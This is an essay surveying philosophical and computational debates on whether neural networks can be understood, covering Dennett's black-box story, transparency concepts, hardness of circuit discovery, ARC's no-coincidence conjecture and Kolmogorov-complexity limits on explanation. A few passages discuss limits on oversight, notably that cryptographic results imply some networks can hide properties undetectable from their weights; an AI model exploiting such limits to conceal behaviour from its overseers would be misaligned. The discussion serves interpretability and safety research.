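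Zakai shows a language model a passage from a fantasy novel in which a soldier yells at a man named Crevyzik to run. The model summarises the scene correctly, although the name is almost certainly not in its training text. It may have recognised from the grammar that the word is a name and then treated it as a variable, like *x* in algebra, or it may have done something looser. We can't determine which from anything on Guest and colleagues' list.

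### From one unit to many

The preprint also compares networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two inputs, its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to examples. A single unit in a network does much the same arithmetic. In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues ask what changes when there are thousands of units, if we already understand one.

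Zakai answers that a group of units can do things that a single one cannot. A classic example is the rule "exactly one of two lights is on". Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a light that is on and 0 for one that is off. The formula gives a probability above one half exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. To follow the rule, b must be negative (both lights off), w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive (one light on), and w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative (both on). But then the sum of w₁ + b and w₂ + b, which is w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is positive. Subtracting the negative quantity w₁ + w₂ + b from it leaves b, so b would have to be positive as well as negative, and no choice of weights lets a single unit follow the rule.

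Two units that feed into a third can implement the rule. For simplicity, suppose each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. One unit can detect that at least one light is on and the other that both are, and the third outputs 1 when only the "at least one" detector outputs 1. A network with the same layout can also implement the rule with one unit that detects that only the left light is on, another that detects that only the right light is on, and a third that outputs 1 if either of them does.

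These two networks have the same structure, purpose and target function, and both always give the right answer, but they fail differently when damaged. Disabling the detector for "both" makes one network give the wrong answer when both lights are on, and disabling the detector for "only the right" makes the other fail when only the right light is on. So the things on Guest and colleagues' list do not determine which algorithm a network uses. Anyone could work out the algorithm by reading the weights of networks this small, but doing so for a network with billions of weights is a research project.

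Zakai appeals to two much more general theorems. A network with enough units between its input and output can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes, and a network that runs in a loop with unlimited memory can carry out any computation. These theorems are weaker evidence than he sometimes suggests, because a big enough lookup table can also approximate any reasonable function, and nobody thinks lookup tables are hard to understand. He grants that a given network may be too small to run a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training can find every algorithm a network could run.

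Studying what trained networks do is more informative. Zakai cites research on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network computes quantities that often match human ideas about the game, such as what each piece is worth and whether a player can capture the queen.

### Storing data

Guest and colleagues do accept that something about networks is not understood. Zakai quotes them as saying it is "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They compare a network to a library that someone has scanned and made searchable. A reader wants to understand the documents and isn't particularly interested in the paper or the query language.

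But people designed the query language, and many programmers know it well, whereas nobody designed the method a network uses to retrieve what it has learned. Zakai adds that compressing data takes an algorithm too, and borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is probably to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. Similarly, a chess network might compress its training games by adding up the value of each side's pieces and ignoring where they stand. This would throw away most of the data, but it would let the network judge positions it had never seen.

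A large language model cannot simply store its training data. In *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, jacktlab notes that a small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The data alone also does not determine what a network learns. Zakai points out that larger networks often play better chess than smaller ones trained on the same games.

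### How much of this is about the word "understand"?

Zakai thinks scientists also use "understanding" in ways other than the preprint's, but doesn't think the preprint's use is wrong. Guest and colleagues themselves complain that the word is not a technical term in these debates.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner define understanding as a matter of degree. People understand something to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it in detail, and intervene to control it, or at least describe how one would. Someone who knows only the structure, purpose and target function of a translation network can predict that it will translate, but she cannot say which sentences it will get wrong or which of its parts to change. She understands it a little, and nobody can prove Guest and colleagues wrong if they want to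 call that "understanding".

In physics, people use the word "understanding" for both kinds of knowledge. Newton's laws describe how one billiard ball hits another. Physicists already knew these laws when they developed statistical mechanics, which explains how enormous numbers of colliding particles behave. Zakai observes that no one disputes that this improved their understanding.

The word "mechanism" causes similar trouble. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) discusses a strict standard on which a mechanistic explanation must include every causally relevant part and operation. By that standard, even a full mathematical description of a network is only a sketch of a mechanism, because it leaves out the hardware. Interpretability researchers want to know the algorithm, but they are usually happy to leave out the hardware.

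But some of the dispute is about facts. According to Zakai, the preprint also claims that networks can only provide correlations and that they only store data. If this means that a network never follows a procedure, OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks is a counterexample. How much of a large model works by following procedures is an open question, and defining "understanding" won't answer it.

Although Guest and colleagues attack mysterianism, they also claim that something is impossible in principle. In a passage Zakai quotes, they say that no one can bridge Marr's levels, in engineered or biological systems, and they connect this with a puzzle from the philosopher Leibniz. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill, and seeing only parts that push one another, never a thought. Zakai takes them to mean that nobody will find thoughts or feelings by inspecting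 a network's arithmetic, and he agrees. If they also mean that nobody can connect a network's arithmetic to its algorithm, the example of the two lights shows that they are wrong, at least for small networks.

Both sides reject the popular argument that since nobody knows how a network works, it might be conscious.

### Two boxes and a wire

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a story about scientists who can trace every step inside some machines but still cannot explain what the machines do. The machines run ordinary computer programs, but the scientists are in much the same position as people who study trained networks.

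Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. A long copper wire connects it to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. When the scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and when they press *b*, the green light flashes. In a few billion trials, the amber light never seems to come on. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so the scientists expect to find a simple difference in the signal, such as one pulse for *a* and two for *b*.

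The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros. They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through billions of operations to the signal that turns on a light, and they understand each step.

The scientists then disconnect box A and send their own strings to box B. A copy of an old red string turns the light red again. If they change a single digit, the amber light almost always comes on, as it does for nearly all random strings. But they cannot tell what colour a new string will produce without running it through box B or doing the same operations by hand. Some theorists conclude that the colours are emergent, by which they mean that nobody could predict them, even in principle, by analysing the digits.

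Box A contains another ordinary computer. At each press, it reads a clock and uses the time to decide how to build a string. This explains why the strings never repeat, but not why button *a* gives red on all but about one press in a billion.

Finally, Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, arrive and explain how they work. Each spent years filling a database with facts. Button *a* makes box A choose a sentence that is true according to its database and send it in English, using the standard code for text. Button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence into its own language, checks it against its own database, and flashes red for true or green for false. It flashes amber for anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence, including one with a typing error. With this explanation, anyone can make a string that causes box B to flash red by encoding a sentence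 such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

The scientists could explain every single flash, but not why *a* gives red. Tracing a few billion more flashes in the same way would not have helped, because the red strings have nothing obvious in common as patterns of digits. Dennett grants that some description in terms of digits alone must pick them out, since the boxes are only computers. But he thinks it would be hopelessly complicated, and that only a description that mentions meaning is short enough to be useful. A more accurate description of the red strings than "true" is "fairly short English sentences that are true according to box B's database", because the databases contain mistakes and some true sentences are too long to send.

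The theorists were too quick to say that the flashes were unexplainable in principle, because each flash followed from a program that always gave the same result for the same string. Real scientists might also have cracked the code without Al and Bo's help. Computers usually store each English character as eight binary digits, the first of which is zero, and a code-breaker would probably have spotted that pattern soon.

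jacktlab adds a stranger to the story, who uses pencil and paper to predict the colour of new strings and is right 95% of the time. He may have memorised the circuits and be tracing them at enormous speed, in which case he understands no more than the scientists do. It is far more likely that he has found a simpler rule. Crook and Kästner's definition separates the two cases, because it asks for predictions that don't need the exact calculation.

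Al and Bo understand the boxes because they built them and decided what the strings would mean. Engineers who train a network know its circuits as well as the scientists knew the boxes, but they did not decide what its internal activity would mean, and they have nobody to ask. Dennett also made his scientists' task easier by giving them a simple rule to find, which a trained network may not have.

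### Opaque to whom, and in what way?

Paul Humphreys's 2009 account describes two kinds of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if her own nature prevents her from ever knowing everything relevant to how it works. In the milder case, a process is opaque to her at a given time if she does not yet know all of this, though she might find out later. Humphreys was thinking of simulations with far more steps than a person could check.

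Whether box B is opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every operation in it is relevant, the box is essentially opaque to human beings, even after Al and Bo have explained it. If the only relevant fact is that it checks sentences for truth, it stopped being opaque when they explained it. Humphreys's definition does not settle what counts as relevant, so Guest and colleagues and Zakai could both accept the definition and still disagree.

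In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm a program follows as a whole. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used. The scientists in the story had plenty of run transparency, since they could follow any string through box B, but no functional transparency.

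The same is roughly true of researchers with full access to a large network. Structural transparency is harder to apply to networks. The code that runs a network is fairly short, and the engineers who wrote it understand it, as Guest and colleagues stress. But the code only specifies how to combine the weights with the input. The learned algorithm depends on the weights, and a researcher who doesn't know that algorithm can't say how the weights carry it out.

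Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable, however complex they get. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images. When a hospital put it into use, its ratings matched experts' 90% of the time across four categories.

To explain why the network rated one image as dense, Erasmus and colleagues would list the pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The rating can be deduced from these. This fits the account that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave in the 1940s, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and circumstances. Erasmus and colleagues argue that networks also fit three later accounts, which explain events by statistical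 laws, by causal processes or by the parts and activities of a mechanism. Complexity cannot make a network less explainable, because a deduction with more steps is still a deduction and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

They think complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for instance by covering only one patient's image or by replacing the network with a simpler approximation.

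Some philosophers would object that an explanation has to produce understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, and that doing so is part of learning. They admit that, on their view, many bad explanations still count as explanations. This seems acceptable, since a correct proof is still a proof when a reader can't follow it.

But their deduction explains only why a particular input led to a particular output, which the scientists could already explain about the boxes. A radiologist will also want to know what the network responds to in general. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a model may predict well because it has learned a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of its training data. The radiologist can't learn from a list of weights and pixels which of these she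 is relying on. Each rating has an explanation however complex the network is, but there may be no general rule to find.

The list would probably also include a great deal that made no difference. Erasmus and colleagues say that an accurate network's complexity is relevant to explaining what it does, unlike a hex on salt, which is irrelevant to explaining why the salt dissolved. But for some behaviours, most of that complexity is irrelevant. OpenAI's researchers switched off nearly all of their small model, and it could still close its quotation marks correctly.

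Crook and Kästner give two reasons why networks are hard to understand. Training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, and the explanation, once found, may be complicated. The boxes had only the first problem, because the explanation Al and Bo supplied was simple enough for a child to use. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Crook and Kästner quote, expects networks to have the second problem too. She argues that the trained networks neuroscientists use to model the brain would be far less intelligible than the simpler models they used before, even if someone wrote out all the equations by hand, because the networks' equations are nonlinear and contain many more terms.

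## Are there questions about a network that no feasible method can answer?

Chirimuuta worries that people could have a network's equations and still be unable to understand them. Computer scientists ask whether any procedure, carried out by a person or a machine, could extract certain facts from those equations, and how long it would take.

### What a procedure can decide

Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether other programs will stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "boo". No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. In the case of "boo", we can turn any program Q into a second program that runs Q silently and then prints "boo". The second program prints "boo" exactly when Q stops, so a procedure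 that could always detect "boo" could also always determine whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

For a network with a fixed input length, any question about which inputs lead to which outputs is decidable, meaning that some method always finishes and gives the right answer. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, and each pass through the network ends after a fixed number of steps. To find out whether the network ever ranks a swear word as the most likely next token, for example, one could run it on every possible input and check the results.

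Rice's theorem applies to a network only if the network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, such as a notepad that never fills up. No physical computer has unlimited memory. Chatbots do run in a loop, because they add each new token to the text and then run the network again. But suppose a chatbot can take in only the last thousand tokens and always picks the most likely next one. It must eventually either stop or return to a thousand-token stretch it has already had in view, after which it will repeat itself forever. Anyone with a complete record could spot the repetition, so even the question of whether this chatbot will ever stop is decidable. When the theorem does apply, someone might still prove that a particular chatbot never swears, just as programmers prove that particular programs stop.

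### 10²³⁵ prompts

Decidability is a weak guarantee, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵, possible 50-token prompts. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Testing a trillion prompts per second for every atom since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10¹⁰⁹ prompts by now, a negligible fraction of the total. Fifty tokens is only a few sentences, and commercial chatbots accept far longer prompts.

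Testing a sample doesn't solve this problem. If an engineer tries a million random prompts and never sees a swear word ranked first, she can be fairly confident that it happens on fewer than about three prompts in a million. But with 10²³⁵ possible prompts, that could still be as many as 3 × 10²²⁹, and someone might search for one deliberately.

As with the forgotten password on an encrypted drive, this is technically a practical limit, but no physical machine could ever reach the end of the list.

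The question may still be answerable in another way. For example, the engineer might find that the last layer subtracts a huge constant from the score of every swear word. She could then prove, without running any prompts, that no swear word will ever have the highest score.

The number 10²³⁵ rules out only one method, trying everything. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, comes closer to the argument Comte lacked, which would also cover methods nobody has thought of.

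### Hard to find, easy to check

A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and routing are NP-hard, and people have searched for quick methods for them for more than fifty years without success. Most computer scientists believe there are none, which would mean that P, the class of problems that are quick to solve, differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If P and NP do differ, a proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out any quick method for solving it, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

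Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply this theory to the search for circuits. They define several queries a researcher might make about a network's parts. One query asks for a sufficient circuit, a subset of components that still produces the network's output when everything else is switched off. Another asks for a set of components whose removal changes the output. In patching queries, the researcher looks for a set of components that, when overwritten with their activity on a different input, makes the network produce its output for that input. Many of these queries have a local version, which concerns a single input, and a global version, which concerns all inputs.

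If a network has 1,000 components, each either in the circuit or out of it, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, and every extra component doubles the number. Checking one subset on one input takes a single run, but finding a small subset that works on that input is NP-hard. Finding one that works on every input is generally harder still, because even checking a candidate would mean considering all the inputs.

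Even a search limited to small circuits can take too long. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 components out of 1,000, far fewer than 10³⁰¹, but a machine testing a trillion of them a second would still need more than 8,000 years. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of the queries they study remain intractable even when features of the network or the circuit, such as its depth, are restricted. For many queries, no quick method can guarantee even an approximate answer, whether that means one within a fixed number of components of the best answer, one within a fixed multiple of it, or one that is right with high probability.

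Their results concern multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. Language models contain such networks, so the difficulty is unlikely to go away in these larger systems. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) had earlier proved something similar about models of the brain. Neuroscientists often want to know which neurons are vital to a behaviour, meaning that deactivating them eliminates it. Sharma showed that finding these neurons is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Even simulating the circuit is that hard in these models. Simulating a network without loops is easier, because one pass through it gives the output.

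### Settling for less

Some of the queries are easy. For example, one can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one group, such as pictures of faces, and weakly to every input in another by running the network on both groups and comparing each neuron's responses.

Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is quick to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, a working circuit in which at least one component is essential. Suppose the 1,000 components are lined up and switched off from the left, and the network gives its usual output with none of them off but not with all of them off. At some point, switching off one more component must break it. The first test is with 500 components off. If the network still works, there is a breaking point further to the right, so the next test is with 750 off. Otherwise, the next test is with 250 off. Continuing this way finds a breaking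 point in about ten tests. The components still on just before that point form a working circuit whose leftmost component is essential, but it may contain hundreds of others that do nothing useful.

A more thorough approach, called a greedy search, removes components one at a time, undoing any removal that breaks the circuit, until no single component can be removed. It can also leave useless parts behind. For example, two neurons might always cancel out, one raising the output and the other lowering it by the same amount. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so a greedy search keeps both, although removing the pair would change nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that in infinitely many cases, greedy searches fail to reach a circuit from which no set of components can be removed.

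A circuit with a few unnecessary parts may still be a good explanation. OpenAI's account of how its model closes quotation marks would still be nearly as informative if someone found a version with one fewer neuron. Researchers can also change the question. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites the hardness result and uses "soft" circuits, which avoid a strict choice between including a component and leaving it out. The proofs are more worrying for anyone who needs a guarantee, such as a regulator who wants to know that no other small set of components could produce the same behaviour.

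### Reasons for a decision

Other researchers have studied explanations that mention only a network's inputs. When a bank's network turns down a loan, the applicant may want to know which facts about her were enough to settle it. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could flip the decision if they changed. A sufficient reason can end up including nearly everything on the form if it must hold without exception, so many researchers require only that the decision stay the same with some probability, such as 95%.

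*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises a 2020 proof by Pablo Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest exceptionless sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple questions, and people often recommend it as a model anyone can understand. The problem is harder still for neural networks. The result for trees suggests that computational hardness is a poor measure of how mysterious a system is, because a person can read every branch of a tree and still have no quick way to find the smallest reason for one of its decisions.

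Bassan and colleagues found that explaining a network's decisions in general can be easier than explaining a single decision. Suppose a fire alarm sounds if either of two sensors detects smoke, and each sensor independently does so half the time. Today only sensor 2 detected smoke, and the alarm sounded. Someone who doesn't know today's readings would give the alarm a 75% chance of sounding. If she learns that sensor 1 detected nothing, the chance falls to 50%, and it rises to 100% once she also learns that sensor 2 detected smoke. Adding a true fact made the partial explanation worse, so a greedy search for an explanation can fail.

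Averaged over all cases, fixing an extra feature never makes the output less likely to stay the same. If we compare two random occasions without fixing either sensor, the alarm does the same thing on both 62.5% of the time. This rises to 75% if the occasions agree about sensor 1, and to 100% if they agree about both sensors. A greedy search for a general reason therefore always ends with a set from which no feature or group of features can be removed without making the reason insufficient. With 1,000 features, the search has to evaluate at most about half a million sets, rather than all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible ones.

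The quick method works for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, provided that the average is over a fixed collection of examples. The corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard. The contrast is sharper when the task is to find the smallest possible reason. In the general case, a greedy search gets within a bounded factor of the smallest size if the features are independent, but for a single decision no quick method can guarantee any bound unless P equals NP.

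Bassan and colleagues show that a model can have many general reasons from which nothing can be removed, perhaps on the order of 10²⁹⁹ with 1,000 features. A search that returns one of them has therefore not found the only reason. A general reason, like an average loss, can also look excellent and still miss the rare input that matters most.

### Awkward networks and ordinary ones

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Researchers typically prove that a problem about networks is NP-hard by showing how to turn any logic puzzle into a network, so that finding the small circuit also solves the puzzle. If P and NP differ, no fast method can handle all such networks, but nobody has shown that gradient descent tends to produce them.

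Engineers routinely solve problems that are NP-hard in general. Chip designers, for example, check their circuits with programs that solve huge logic puzzles. Such puzzles are NP-hard in the worst case, but the ones that come up in chip design usually have a structure that the programs can exploit. Training a network is NP-hard too. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to find weights that fit a set of examples, even for a network with only three units. People now train far larger networks anyway, so worst-case hardness doesn't settle what is possible in practice.

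Trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case for a similar reason. Gradient descent finds them by many small improvements, so their parts probably had to be useful before training finished. Researchers can also influence the result, as OpenAI did by forcing most of its small model's weights to zero. This gives some hope but no guarantee, because some problems, including those modern encryption depends on, are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones.

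*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) points out that cryptographic results imply that some networks have properties no efficient examiner could detect from the weights. Unlike most limits on understanding, this one applies equally to people, software and other AI systems, because it depends only on how much computing the examiner can do. It is probably the best candidate for an in-principle limit on interpretability, although it rests on unproved assumptions. The cryptographic results concern only whether such networks can exist, not how often they arise when nobody is trying to hide anything.

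### Do striking regularities have reasons?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to state precisely why ordinary networks might be explainable. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

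The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) applies this idea to networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a network with random weights, which would be a very unlikely coincidence if nothing about its structure explained it. ARC believes that something about the structure always does explain it. Because such a general belief is difficult to argue about, ARC proposed a mathematical conjecture that captures part of it.

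The conjecture concerns circuits of logic gates, which are unrelated to the circuits that researchers look for inside networks. Each one turns a string of 3n ones and zeros into another string of the same length, and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has the property of interest if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending that way too, so one would expect about 1,024 matches. The probability of no matches is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

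Some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so it can never produce a match. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason. Formally, the conjecture is that there is a quick procedure for checking a circuit together with a hint, which serves as the explanation. For every circuit with the property, some hint of manageable length would make the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no hint would. For n = 10, a computer could try all million inputs, but for n = 100 there would be about 10⁶⁰, far too many to try, so a hint would be very useful.

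The 99% figure matters because if the checker had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, a hint would amount to a short proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC asks only for strong evidence, so its checker is allowed to be wrong sometimes.

ARC had to discard simpler versions of the conjecture. One concerned circuits with a single output that is always 1. A checker could pass that test without any hint by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so the conjecture might have been true even if no explanations existed. ARC admits that someone might find a similar trick for the current version, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason.

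ARC also does not think that every oddity has a reason. Hilton, a researcher there, suggests as a rule of thumb that the principle applies when coincidences turn up much more often than luck would produce. For example, ten binary digits can pick out about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there is no reason to look for explanations of those ten.

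### What the conjecture would and would not establish

Dunbar and Aaronson think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, they say, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change its research direction.

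Even if the conjecture is true, so that a suitable hint exists and is quick to check, the hint may not be quick to find. The same gap between checking and finding a solution makes NP-hard problems hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to close this gap by building the explanation during training, as each piece of structure first appears. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also presents this approach as a response to the cryptographic result, since structure that is undetectable in the finished weights might be visible while it is forming.

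The other gap is that the hint is an explanation for a computer to use, for instance to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC isn't looking for explanations that humans can follow. A network could therefore be fully explainable in ARC's sense even if nobody who works with it can understand it.

Random logic circuits are also very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson took a step towards closing this gap by studying when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs on different inputs are almost unrelated. They found that this depends on the function each unit applies to its weighted sum. If the function's average output is zero when its input follows a bell curve centred on zero, the similarity between any two outputs shrinks rapidly from layer to layer. The common function that turns negative values into zero has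 an average above zero, and in the networks they study it makes different inputs look more and more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from its output corrects this by bringing the average to zero. Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a new setting for the conjecture, but their result is an approximation for very wide networks, and the networks are untrained.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the programme will succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he finds the principle plausible at best, even for mathematics, and points out that nobody has built a formal language for the informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing. He is more worried about facts that a network picked up from its data. If a model follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American politics, not in the model, so an explanation of the model has to take that fact as given.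 But if researchers may take anything as given, they could also assume that "the model behaves well when we ask it to", which is what they need to explain. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts researchers may take as given.

In a 2026 comment replying to his post, ARC took a bolder position. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they concern the outside world. For example, ARC thinks it should be able to work out from the programs themselves how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a number of games. This makes the aim clearer and makes it easier to tell if ARC fails.

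ARC has not announced a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. It suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove the conjecture even if it is true, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more practical goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

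The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has managed this for some networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers plain layered networks. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates from the weights how that description changes at each layer, without running the network on any particular input. But random networks have no learned structure to explain. The ARC overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

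## Can a network be too complex to have a short explanation?

The length of an explanation matters a great deal to people, but hardly at all to ARC, which would accept an explanation that only a computer can use. A network with a trillion weights may be too complicated for any short account of it to be accurate. Mathematicians have an exact measure of how short an account of something can be, and it partly supports this suspicion.

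### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million digits long, but one line of code prints it, so its complexity is low. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another if a translator comes first, and the translator's length is the same for every program. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to AI systems, so a network's complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the network for every input.

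Most strings have no short description, and simple counting proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, or bits. To shorten one of them by more than k bits, someone needs a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the 2ⁿ strings that are n bits long, fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million, and 20 bits is less than the storage needed for three letters of ordinary text.

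This doesn't show that trained networks lack short descriptions, because training doesn't pick weights at random from all the possible ones. Nobody can settle the matter by calculating a network's complexity, either, because no program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also have to be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

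In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms a machine could list, there is a length L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string has a complexity above L. For the usual axioms of mathematics, L is tiny compared with a large network. An engineer can therefore prove that a network has a short description by producing one, but if she fails to find one, she can't prove that none exists.

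### Dennett's bar codes

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used the same mathematics to say when a pattern is real. For him, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit-by-bit record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He had a computer print six pictures of five black bars. Each picture had ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones in each row. The computer also added random errors, many more in some pictures than in others.

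Recording every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly clean, describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes far fewer. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so nine wrong dots add about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list takes about 2,250 bits, more than the full record, even though anyone can still see the bars. But when each dot has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, a more efficient code can record which ones are wrong in about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in all. That leaves up to 170 bits for describing the bars. If half the dots are wrong, no code can save bits on average, and Dennett considers the pattern gone, although the same program printed the picture.

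But people don't always want every dot. Sometimes "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is enough, because it doesn't matter which ones are wrong, and sometimes "bars" is enough. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* adds that random data are very easy to describe if the aim is to reproduce the kind of data rather than a particular sample. A program that reproduces a particular record of a million coin tosses is unlikely to be much shorter than the record, but anyone can produce a similar record by tossing a coin.

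### The price of a perfect explanation

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the network must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the network on every input, its program would also be a program for the network, so the network would be no more complex than the explanation. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It doesn't establish whether the two differ on one input or on most of them, or whether the difference matters.

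Rao proves that for a table that assigns a random yes or no to every possible input, any explanation less than about 18% as long as the table will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation that lists 60% of the answers and puts "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. But a network that has learned something useful is unlike a random table.

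Rao also gives bounds for smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change. One can explain such a function approximately by dividing each input's range into steps and listing one output value for every combination of steps. With ten steps per input, a function of three inputs needs 1,000 values, and a function of 1,000 inputs needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰. These figures are for the worst case, and some smooth functions have much shorter explanations. For example, "always 7" explains a function that always outputs 7, no matter how many inputs it has.

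Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. Suppose a complete explanation of a chatbot allows a computer to work out Q(y|x), the probability that the chatbot gives reply y to question x. With an efficient code, one can then record the right reply in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, because likely replies get short codes. The explanation and this code together are enough to produce the reply, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that turns the question into the reply. If C(y|x) is the length of that program, then, leaving out some small terms,

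length of explanation − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x).

A good chatbot gives the right reply a high probability, which makes the logarithm small. If the right replies are also complex, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a network performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. The result also covers explanations of a network's internal activity, since that activity can be counted as part of its output.

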